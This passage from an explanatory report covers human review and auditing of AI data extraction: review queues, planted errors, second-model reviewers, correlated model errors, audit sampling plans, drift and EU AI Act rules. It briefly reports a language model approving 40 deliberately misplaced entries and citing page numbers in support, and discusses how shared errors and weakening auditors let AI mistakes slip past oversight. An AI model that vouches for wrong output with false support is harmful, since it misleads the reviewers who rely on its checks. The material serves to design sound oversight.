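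In the short queue, the clerk can also wrongly change a larger share of the correct values before review stops reducing the number of errors. The limit is 14%, compared with 0.8% in the long queue.

This arrangement leaves 50 errors unseen among the 9,000 accepted fields. If they are spread evenly, the error rate is 0.56% for each type of field. That is low enough to leave invoice totals unchecked, but too high for bank account numbers unless the clerk often introduces errors into correct ones. The firm may therefore want to check every account number, whatever its score. Adding them all to the short queue would roughly halve the proportion of errors in it, so it makes sense to review them separately.

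### Planting known errors

Real targets are much rarer in airport security. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. This makes targets more common, gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they found one, and measures how many they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

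The 88% applies to real weapons only if the planted ones look real. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners could learn to look for image flaws instead of weapons, and their scores would then overstate how well they detect real weapons.

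At the invoice firm, planting 89 errors among 1,000 invoice totals would raise the share of wrong totals from 2% to 10%. Checking the planted errors would take about 45 minutes a day, and the firm could use the results to estimate the clerk's detection rate to within about eight percentage points. The planted values should imitate the system's past mistakes, such as subtotals entered as totals, because random digits may be easier to spot. The software must restore the correct values before the firm pays the invoices.

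*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies whose AI agents do research. The company would plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A firm that uses confidence scores could plant errors before the scoring step, to test whether the errors are routed to the clerk as well as whether the clerk catches them.

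### Feedback and probabilities

The second study by Epping and colleagues tested whether the mix of known items changes how people judge the unknown ones. On DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes, 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback only on those. In every condition, 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. The experimenters varied whether 20% or 50% of the known images showed cancerous cells, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

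When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the others. Balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a review queue where 15% of values are wrong, but if only 2% are wrong, the extra false corrections could easily outnumber the extra errors caught.

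Asking for probabilities helped when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers. In the 20% feedback condition, nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while averaged probabilities missed far fewer. The best result came from also correcting people's tendency to give probabilities that were too low. The known images showed how to convert a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

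ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here α stretches or compresses the stated probabilities and β shifts them up or down. For example, with α at 1 and β at 1.7, 36% becomes about 75%.

Epping and colleagues first applied this correction to each participant separately. This raised individual misses to 58%, and averaging the answers barely helped. In one set of averages, about three quarters of the images scored between 29% and 43% were cancerous. A second correction, fitted to the averages, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

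This accuracy takes a lot of labor. If the firm used nine clerks and the same share of known items for its 1,000 doubtful fields, the clerks would have to make 13,500 judgments, compared with 10,000 for one clerk checking every field. With a single clerk, the known items would add about 250 minutes of work a day. Two of the study's authors work for Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs, and the study covers only one kind of image.

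Epping and colleagues recommend that firms that plant known items use two separate sets. One should contain errors at the same rate as the real work, to measure performance, and the other can contain them at whatever rate best counters the reviewers' bias.

### Entering the value again

A person who types a value without seeing the machine's answer can't approve that answer out of habit. For account numbers, independent entry was also far cheaper than checking the machine's answer.

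In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors while entering 20 data sheets. They then randomly assigned 412 students to check the entries by eye, read them aloud alone, read them aloud with a partner, or enter everything a second time (double entry). Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other methods, but slower. In an earlier, smaller experiment at the same university, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) found that checking by eye left 14 times as many errors in the data as double entry.

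When the students who used double entry did make mistakes, they had matched the two entries to each other instead of to the data sheet, sometimes adding a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. At the invoice firm, that person should read the account number from the invoice before looking at either entry.

Typing a value twice helps less when the hard part is deciding what the value should be. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The rates were 0.29% for single entry, 0.14% for double entry and 6.57% for extracting data from medical records. The studies covered different data, so the comparison is rough. In a randomised trial, 26 pairs of people extracted data from medical papers. The error rate was 15% when both people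 worked independently and then settled their differences, and 16% when one extracted and the other verified. Independent work took about an hour longer per paper.

For the firm, this favours independent entry for account numbers. For spending categories, a clearer written rule would probably do more good.

### Showing the source and acting on doubts

A screen that shows the relevant part of the invoice beside the extracted value saves the clerk from searching for it. The same trial of 26 pairs also tested software that linked each value to its place in the paper, but the links did not improve accuracy. Verification with the links left 17% of the data wrong and took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary verification, perhaps because someone had to create them. An extraction system that creates the links automatically would avoid that work.

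A reference to the source can also give a reviewer false confidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped columns and rows in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to check it. The model approved all 40 misplaced entries and cited page numbers in support. A clerk needs to see the passage itself, with enough of the surrounding text to tell that the £1,000 on the Harbour Paper invoice is labelled "subtotal".

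Reviewers don't always act on an error they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. Extraction software can partly address this by withholding any value a clerk marks as doubtful. The clerk should be able to mark a value without supplying a replacement, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer values when they had to type one.

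### Shorter sessions and limited queues

The firm could limit review sessions to 30 minutes to keep clerks' attention from fading. A clerk would then check about 60 fields per session, so the queue of 1,000 would take 17 sessions, which is more than one clerk's working day. The argument for such limits comes from vigilance experiments and queueing models, which don't show how long a session should be for people checking documents.

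A limit on the queue forces the firm to choose what to leave out. Confidence alone is a poor guide, because it ignores the cost of an error. A better order uses the average saving from a check, qd(c − R) − r, with the costs and 80% detection rate from the earlier example:

| Field | Chance that it is wrong | Minutes saved by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account number | 0.5% | 11.5 |
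| Invoice total | 15% | 6.6 |
| Spending category | 60% | −0.02 |

The account number comes first even though it is by far the most likely to be right. False corrections would reduce all three savings, especially the saving for the account number.

The firm also needs a rule for fields that don't fit in the review queue. If the software accepts them automatically, more errors will go uncaught on busy days. If it holds them all, suppliers will get paid late. The firm could hold account numbers until a clerk is free and accept the categories without review.

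### One decision for a meaningful batch

Having reviewers make fewer, larger decisions makes each one more likely to contain an error. If 2% of fields are wrong and errors are independent, 18% of ten-field invoices contain at least one error. A clerk who approves whole invoices also makes 1,000 decisions a day instead of 10,000. The clerk still has to find the wrong field among ten, so the invoice screen should highlight the doubtful ones.

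Grouping invoices by supplier can reveal errors that no single invoice shows. If the system started entering Harbour Paper's subtotals as totals, a list of the supplier's last 20 invoices would show that the totals had all dropped by a sixth. Grouping unrelated items, like the claims in Cigna's batches, doesn't reveal such errors.

The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is only weak evidence for larger decisions, because nobody measured how many bad plans the users approved.

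### A second AI as reviewer

AI reviewers don't get tired, but some find far more errors than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on astrophysics and machine learning papers with deliberately inserted errors. Two openly available models trained for reviewing found fewer than 3% of the errors, while the best systems found more than 80% of at least one type.

A second model is most useful as a check when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 fields from papers on knee surgery. GPT-5.2 got 25 fields entirely wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21. They were both wrong on 15 fields, compared with the one or two expected if their errors had been independent.

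Gemini also failed on 60% of the fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong. If the firm's two models shared errors at that rate, 12 of the 20 wrong invoice totals would be wrong in both outputs. Comparing the outputs would expose the other 8, plus any of the 12 where the two wrong values differed.

Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, checking for disagreement between them could therefore catch a smaller share of their errors.

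Some of this overlap comes from the documents and instructions that the models share. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, splits a model's answer into three parts:

answer = true value + shared error + the model's own error

Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal an error they share, because subtracting one answer from the other cancels that error along with the true value. If the OCR text of the Harbour Paper invoice gives £1,280 instead of £1,200, every model that reads the text may return £1,280. The difference between their answers would then be zero, as it would be if they were all correct.

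Gun tested this on 15,600 annual reports from American companies. Four models looked for numerical limits in the companies' loan terms, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same passages, which software had selected, and followed the same rules. Other models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read a sample of 420 reports in full, and Gun settled the cases where those models disagreed.

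When all four models said that a report contained a limit, 138 of 140 sampled reports did. When all four said that it didn't, about 5% were wrong. In the main sample, Gun traced all 16 of these misses to the shared process:

- In eight, the prompt did not ask for that kind of clause.
- In five, the selection software had left out the passage.
- In two, the limit was a formula, which a later rule did not count as a number.
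- In one, all four models found the limit, but a page break in the quoted sentence caused the software to discard it.

The 5% figure depends on a broad definition of a limit. If only the plainest kind is counted, about 1% of the unanimous negatives were wrong. The readers were language models, so they could share errors of their own. But adding a fifth model to the same process would not have recovered any of the 16 misses.

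A second reader should therefore differ from the first in more than its developer. The firm could give it the page image instead of the OCR text, the whole document instead of selected passages, and its own prompt, written from the firm's definition of each field. It also needs to be allowed enough lookups in the source, since Lijo's AI reviewer caught far fewer planted errors when it could make only a few.

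It is less clear whether changing only the model helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

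### Looking beyond the flagged cases

If people review only what an AI flags, they will miss errors the AI cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the consequences for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of total benefits. A state can reduce these errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before it pays.

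The simulation used audited cases from fiscal year 2024 and compared three ways to direct reviewers. In the first, a statistical model trained on data from the two previous years ranked cases by risk, and reviewers searched the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI read each file and flagged specific discrepancies. In the third, reviewers checked all the flags, then searched the unflagged cases in order of risk.

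| Assumption | Searching part of a case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | any in that part | those visible in the file |

Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI flags 80% of the visible errors and that 80% of its flags are correct. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% limit, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. In jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination got below the limit, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

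Unflagged cases matter because some errors don't show up in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the documents contain nothing for the AI to compare. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flagged cases before the state reached the target. Reviewers can still use a risk score to find households like those where past audits found errors, then look for missing income.

Much of the cost advantage of flags comes from the simulation's assumptions. Correcting an error through flags takes about 8 minutes on average, while searching takes at least 20 minutes per successful check, even if every part searched contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of searches from 50% to 80%, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8. The simulation also keeps success rates constant however rare errors become, and assumes that a ten-minute search can uncover income the applicant never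 reported. Nobody has shown that an AI can find these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes.

The combination narrowly failed in the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate 57% of its payment errors by value and eliminated 55%. One reason was that reviewers who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. In a version where reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions fell below the limit, though usually at a higher cost. A clerk at the invoice firm could miss an error in the same way by correcting a flagged total without checking the account number below it.

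## Using audits to extend or withdraw automation

When the invoice firm reviews only its 1,000 least certain fields, the clerk makes 120 corrections a day. That count would be the same whether the 9,000 accepted fields contained no errors or 500. If the system started entering Harbour Paper's subtotals as totals with high confidence, those values would go unreviewed and the count wouldn't change. To learn the error rate among accepted fields, the firm has to check a random sample of them.

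### Why the sample has to be random

Auditing only the fields that look most suspicious finds more errors, but it can give a misleading error rate for the whole dataset. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that software that flags likely errors is useful for correcting a dataset but gives a biased estimate of its error rate. They also found that people who do estimate error rates often choose the sample size without any statistical reason and make it too small.

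Targeted audits are good at finding where a system performs poorly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tested a language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 values, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An automated auditor that used each result to choose the next case soon concentrated on the weak categories, without being given the cases' categories. Because it selected hard cases, its results could not show the average error rate.

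The firm can do both if it keeps the two sets of results separate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people still understand research that AI has done. It similarly recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling, which draws a set number from each group.

Stratified sampling matters for invoices because the fields differ greatly in risk. A random sample of 280 values from all ten fields would include only about 28 invoice totals. If all 28 were correct, the firm could conclude only that the error rate for totals was probably below 10%. It should therefore draw a separate sample for each field it wants to stop reviewing.

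### The rule of three

If a share q of values is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that n audited values are all right is (1 − q)^n. Before it stops reviewing a field, the firm wants a result that would be unlikely if the error rate were still at break-even. With 95% confidence, that means

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q. This gives the rule of three:

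n ≈ 3/q

The break-even rate for invoice totals is about 1.06%, so the firm needs about 280 clean audits. For bank account numbers, the break-even rate is about 0.02%, so it needs about 14,400. At half a minute each, the audits take a little over two hours for the totals and 120 hours for the account numbers.

The account number figure assumes a reviewer who never changes a right number to a wrong one. If the reviewer does this to one right number in 200, the break-even rate is about 0.64%. About 470 clean audits would then show that the firm is better off without that review, though independent entry might still be worth paying for.

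A clean sample is a demanding test. A system that gets 0.5% of totals wrong no longer needs review, but it has only a 24% chance of getting through 280 audits without an error. The firm can allow some errors if it audits more totals:

| Errors allowed | Totals to audit | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 280 | 24% |
| 1 | about 450 | 34% |
| 5 | about 990 | 62% |
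| 10 | about 1,600 | 82% |

In every row, a system at the break-even rate has about a 5% chance of passing. The largest sample takes about 13 hours to check. If the true error rate is 0.5%, ending the review of totals saves more than four hours a day, so the firm recovers that time within a few days.

The firm has to set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before it starts. If it keeps checking until it sees 280 correct totals in a row, even a system with a 2% error rate will eventually pass. If the firm checked all 1,000 totals a day, such a system would pass after about 15 days on average.

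Zhou and colleagues treat auditing as a series of bets, which lets a firm check the results after every audit without being misled. In the simplest version, the firm audits a random sample of totals, starts with a stake of 1, and bets that the error rate is 0.5% rather than the break-even rate of 1.06%. Each correct total multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.9894, or about 1.0057, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.5/1.06, or about 0.47. If the true error rate is at or above break-even, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The firm can therefore stop reviewing totals as soon as the stake reaches 20.

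Reaching 20 takes about 530 correct totals in a row, and each error adds about 133 more. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% reaches 20 after about 1,600 audits on average. This takes no fewer audits than the last row of the table, but the firm can stop early if the results are good and continue if they are unclear.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that errors are independent, but invoices from the same supplier may be right or wrong together. The firm should therefore count the suppliers in its sample as well as the invoices.

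### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor who catches only some errors makes the system look better than it is. If the auditor catches 80% of errors, the firm needs about 350 clean audits of totals instead of 280. If the auditor catches only 31%, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment on values that broke a definition, the firm would need about 900.

False alarms make a system look less accurate than it is. An auditor who wrongly marks one in 200 correct account numbers as an error would raise about 72 false alarms in 14,400 audits, so even a perfect system would fail. A second person should therefore recheck every reported error against the invoice.

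To avoid anchoring, the auditor should also enter each value without seeing the system's answer.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Passing an audit in March doesn't show that the system is still accurate in June. Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan in 1943 for products that leave a factory in a continuous stream, and it adjusts the amount of checking as the results come in. Hryniewicz (2011) sets out the plan in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*:

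1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of items. At the first bad one, go back to step 1.

The average share of items checked follows from the length of the two phases. Let p be the share of items that are bad, and let Q = (1 − p)^i be the chance that i items in a row are good. Full checking lasts (1 − Q)/(pQ) items on average. During sampling, each item has a chance fp of being both selected and bad, so this phase lasts 1/(fp) items, of which the inspector checks 1/p. Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items gives

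average share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose the firm applies the plan to its 1,000 daily totals, with i = 100 and f = 10%.

| System error rate | Average share checked | Wrong totals that escape per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 23% | 7.7 |
| 2% | 46% | 10.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 |

With these settings, the long-run share of all totals that are wrong and escape correction never exceeds about 1.09%, whatever the system's error rate, provided that the rate is steady and the checker finds every error in the items checked. The share is highest when the system's error rate is about 2%. A worse system gets so much more checking that fewer errors get through.

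Neither condition is safe to assume. If the clerk catches 80% of errors, a system with a 5% error rate lets through about 15 wrong totals a day instead of 2.5, because the clerk misses some errors and, seeing fewer of them, returns to sampling too soon. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an industrial standard that includes Dodge's plan, therefore covers what to do when a second inspector finds a defect the first one passed.

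Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit if the error rate changes over time, but a different one, about 8.2% with the firm's settings. Reaching that limit would require errors to appear mostly while the firm was sampling and disappear whenever full checking resumed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

A sudden rise in the error rate is more realistic. When the firm checks one value in ten, it misses an average of nine wrong values for each one it finds. This is true whether the new error rate is 1% or 50%, though the nine accumulate sooner at a higher rate. Nine wrong totals take up 540 minutes of the firm's time, while nine wrong account numbers take up 27,000 minutes (450 hours). A 10% sample therefore can't replace full review of account numbers unless the firm has another protection, such as holding payments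 to new accounts.

The plan's other weakness is that a single error triggers full checking. Hryniewicz points out that frequent switching makes it hard to organise the work, and a firm would have to keep clerks available at short notice. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second error soon follows the first. Another version also checks the next four items after any error, in case something has suddenly gone wrong.

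*MIL-STD-1916*, an American military standard, adds two rules that suit extraction well. Full checking must resume after production has stopped for more than three working days, and whenever the product's configuration changes or conditions become unstable, even if nobody has found an error. For the firm, a new extraction model or a revised prompt would count as a configuration change.

After a critical defect, the standard also requires inspectors to check everything produced since the last good item they found. That check would recover few of the firm's wrong account numbers. If the error rate had jumped to 5%, the nine wrong numbers that escaped would be spread over about 200 invoices, but the check would typically go back only about ten. Searching all recent invoices from the same supplier would probably find more.

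Statistical agencies were quick to apply such plans to clerical work. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a plan that the US Census Bureau was using to control errors in coding and punched cards, which tolerates occasional errors. A firm using a version of this plan for invoices could check one total at random from every ten until it found a third error, then count the checks it had made. If it had made at least 250, it would continue sampling. If it had made only 150, it would check every total in the next 1,000 invoices, ten for each of the 100 checks below 250.

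This version keeps the long-run share of escaped errors to about 1.08% even if the error rate is unstable, though Girshick warns that stretches of bad output can still get through. A related plan keeps a running tally of all errors since sampling began. Under that plan, a long clean record delays the return to full checking, so a lot of bad output can pass first. A firm should not let a long clean record offset recent errors.

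### Automated injury coding at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has run a system of this kind for more than a decade. Its annual survey collects hundreds of thousands of short descriptions of workplace injuries from employers, and each description needs up to six codes. If a nurse strains her lower back while trying to catch a falling patient, the codes record her occupation, the strain, the lower back, "overexertion in catching" and the patient as the source of the injury.

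Until 2014, people assigned all the codes. The agency first used software only to review their work (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). For survey year 2014, the agency began accepting the software's code whenever the model's confidence exceeded a threshold (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*).

To test whether the software was good enough, BLS created a set of correct codes, as agency economist Alexander Measure (2017) describes in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. BLS drew 1,000 cases at random from 2011 and hid the original codes. Three experts in different regions independently coded each case, and experts in the national office settled the differences.

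The regional experts agreed with each other on 70.4% of codes on average. Some descriptions have no obvious answer. For example, a "firefighter/paramedic" could go under either of two occupations. If BLS had used a single expert to audit the system, many of the errors it recorded would have been matters of opinion.

Measure compared the original human codes, the first software and a newer neural network with the agreed answers:

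| Code | People | First software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source of injury | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

The human codes had already gone through automated consistency checks and review at state and national level, yet almost half the event codes were wrong. The software learned from codes that people had assigned but was more accurate than they were, probably because many human errors were too inconsistent for it to learn. It would have learned any mistake that coders made consistently.

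Many of these errors are small. When Measure counted only the first two digits of each code, people got 82.1% of events right and the neural network 86.7%. Results were weaker on rare codes, which have little effect on the overall figures. When every event code was given equal weight, the network scored 44.4 out of 100.

BLS used simulation to find the threshold that gave the most accurate mix of machine and human codes, as Measure explains in a later presentation, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. For each possible threshold, it used the software's code when confidence was high enough and the human code otherwise, then compared the results with the agreed answers. This method accepts a doubtful machine code if a person would probably do no better, whereas a threshold based on a fixed target, such as 1% errors, would send it to a person anyway.

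The rollout was gradual. The first codes that BLS automated were the three on which the software was most accurate, starting with occupation. Figures in the agency's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* show how the share changed:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
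| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

By 2019 the software assigned about 85% of all codes. In 2020 BLS had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the disease was new and common. The automated share, averaged across the six codes, fell to about 66%. After BLS added COVID cases to the training data, the share rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022. It fell to 81% in 2023, when BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification and could not translate all its old training examples cleanly. The share for nature of injury dropped by 23 percentage points, while the share for occupation, which has a separate classification, rose. BLS last updated these figures in April 2025, and they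 run through 2023.

Both times, BLS knew about the change and selectively reduced automation without waiting for an audit to find errors. In 2020 it withdrew automation only from cases that contained certain words, and ordinary falls and strains still went to the software. A rule like this can miss cases, such as a report that says only that a worker "tested positive for the virus", so a random audit is still useful.

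The percentages measure coverage, and high coverage doesn't prove high accuracy. The accuracy figures come from 2011 cases, which predate COVID and the new classification. In a presentation, Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the system. BLS can tolerate more errors than a payments department because most users see its codes only as totals.

### Drift

Performance can get worse even when nobody at the firm has changed the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right output for the same input changes. A supplier's new invoice layout is an example of data drift. Concept drift occurs if the firm decides in June that paper for training courses belongs under "office supplies" after all.

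Confidence scores may give some warning of data drift, since an unfamiliar layout can lower them. But they don't warn of concept drift if the model hasn't been given the new rule, because it will keep applying the old one to the same invoices with the same confidence. BLS's coverage fell in 2023 because the agency had retrained its software on imperfectly converted examples. If the agency had kept using the old software, coverage could have stayed above 90% while the software assigned codes from an outdated classification.

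When a rule changes, the firm should update the audit instructions the same day, because audits reveal concept drift only if the auditor uses the new rule. It should also return the affected field to full review, as it would after changing the model.

### Replacing the model

Providers that rent out models typically retire a version 12 to 18 months after its general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), which recommends retesting every step that uses a model when the model changes. For account numbers, collecting another 14,400 error-free audits would take about three weeks of checking every number for each new model, or roughly 4% to 6% of the time the model was in use. A system that got only one account number in 20,000 wrong would still fail this test about half the time.

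Providers may also change a model without announcing it. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a test the next. This might have been chance, since even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. The same small, manual study found that tasks with structured output changed more between model versions than database and login functions did, so extraction may also be prone to such changes.

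A cheap first test is to run the old and new versions on the same documents. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic for this purpose:

D = the probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same request

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering or passing the case to a person. A high D means that someone should look at the cases that changed, not that the new version is worse. D also excludes changes in the answer itself. If both versions accept Harbour Paper's total without review, but the old one enters £1,200 and the new one £1,000, the case adds nothing to D. The firm should compare the values too.

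Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 invoice totals wrong and the new one gets 5 wrong. The new model corrects 18 of the old errors, repeats 2 of them exactly and makes 3 new ones. The two outputs differ on 21 invoices, and a clerk who checks only those can establish that the new model makes 15 fewer errors. The clerk won't find the 2 shared errors, however, so the check can't establish either model's error rate.

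The 3 new errors matter even though the average has improved, because they may all come from one supplier whose invoices used to be extracted reliably. Finding such cases may require checking the outputs directly, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal consistently predicts which answers will get worse after an update.

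*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. If the firm reruns a fixed set of old invoices every week, any change in the results must come from the system. Results on fresh invoices also reflect changes in what suppliers send, so if errors rise in the fresh sample but not in the fixed one, the documents have probably changed.

### Keeping people able to review

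Withdrawing automation works only if people can take over the work. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of injury codes that BLS left to people rose from about 8% to 19%, which would more than double the number of codes they had to assign for the same number of cases. An agency that had cut its coding staff to match the 8% share would have struggled, especially since the remaining coders would also have had to learn a new classification.

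Skill may decline along with staff numbers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee automated systems may lose the knowledge needed to judge the output, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that checking is itself a skill that erodes without practice. Neither paper measured this in people who check extracted data. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research on airline pilots and on doctors who perform colonoscopies, whose work depends on physical skill or on recognising what they see in real time. The ability to copy a printed total is unlikely to fade in the same way. But choosing the right spending category or injury code depends on rules that people forget and that change while they are not using them.

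Lost skill can also distort the audit. Suppose the system gets 2% of totals wrong and the auditor catches 80% of the errors. The audit then shows an error rate of 1.6%, above the break-even rate of 1.06%, and the firm keeps reviewing. If the auditor later catches only 40% of the errors, the audit shows 0.8%. The firm would conclude that the system had improved and stop reviewing totals, which would give its staff even less practice.

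When an audit of extracted invoices finds fewer errors, the system may have improved or the auditor may be missing more of them. To tell which, the firm can include invoices with known answers in the audit and track what share of their errors the auditor catches. If that share is falling, the apparent improvement in the system may not be real.

Clerks can also get some of the missing practice from the audit. A clerk who enters 100 randomly chosen totals a day without seeing the system's values has to read ordinary invoices as well as the unusual ones sent to the queue. But at a 0.5% error rate, the clerk would see a real error only about once every two days, so practice in spotting errors would have to come mostly from planted ones. For spending categories, the firm could have two clerks separately classify the same invoices each month and discuss the differences. This would keep the rules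 fresh in their minds and show where the written definitions are unclear.

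## What the law accepts as human oversight

Even where an audit shows that review isn't worth its cost, the law may require a person to be involved. This hardly affects the invoice firm. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a fixed list of uses and to certain regulated products, which don't include paying suppliers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people, not companies such as Harbour Paper. The rules matter much more when the documents concern someone's benefits, job, credit or medical care.

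### When the AI Act exempts extraction

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3), set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The system must be meant for one of four kinds of work:

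1. a narrow procedural task
2. improving the result of something a person has already done
3. detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without changing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. preparing for an assessment

Extraction seems to count as a narrow procedural task. The EU AI Act's preamble, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, gives a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data" as an example of one.

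A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this always involves prediction, assessment or judgement. Copying a date of birth from a form is therefore not profiling, but inferring from a case file that someone is "vulnerable" may be.

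The draft guidelines, which are not binding, interpret the exemption narrowly. Extraction loses it when it forms part of a larger AI system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual in one of the listed uses. These are some of the Commission's examples:

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Converts visa files to text and sorts them into fixed folders, without ranking or hiding anything | can be exempt |
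| Answers a case handler's factual questions about a benefit applicant, such as their age, if the handler must review the information | exempt |
| Summarises medical reports for a benefit decision, if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports | exempt |
| Flags benefit applications with possible inaccuracies for investigation by a person | high-risk |
| Combines application data with other databases and decides who is eligible | high-risk |

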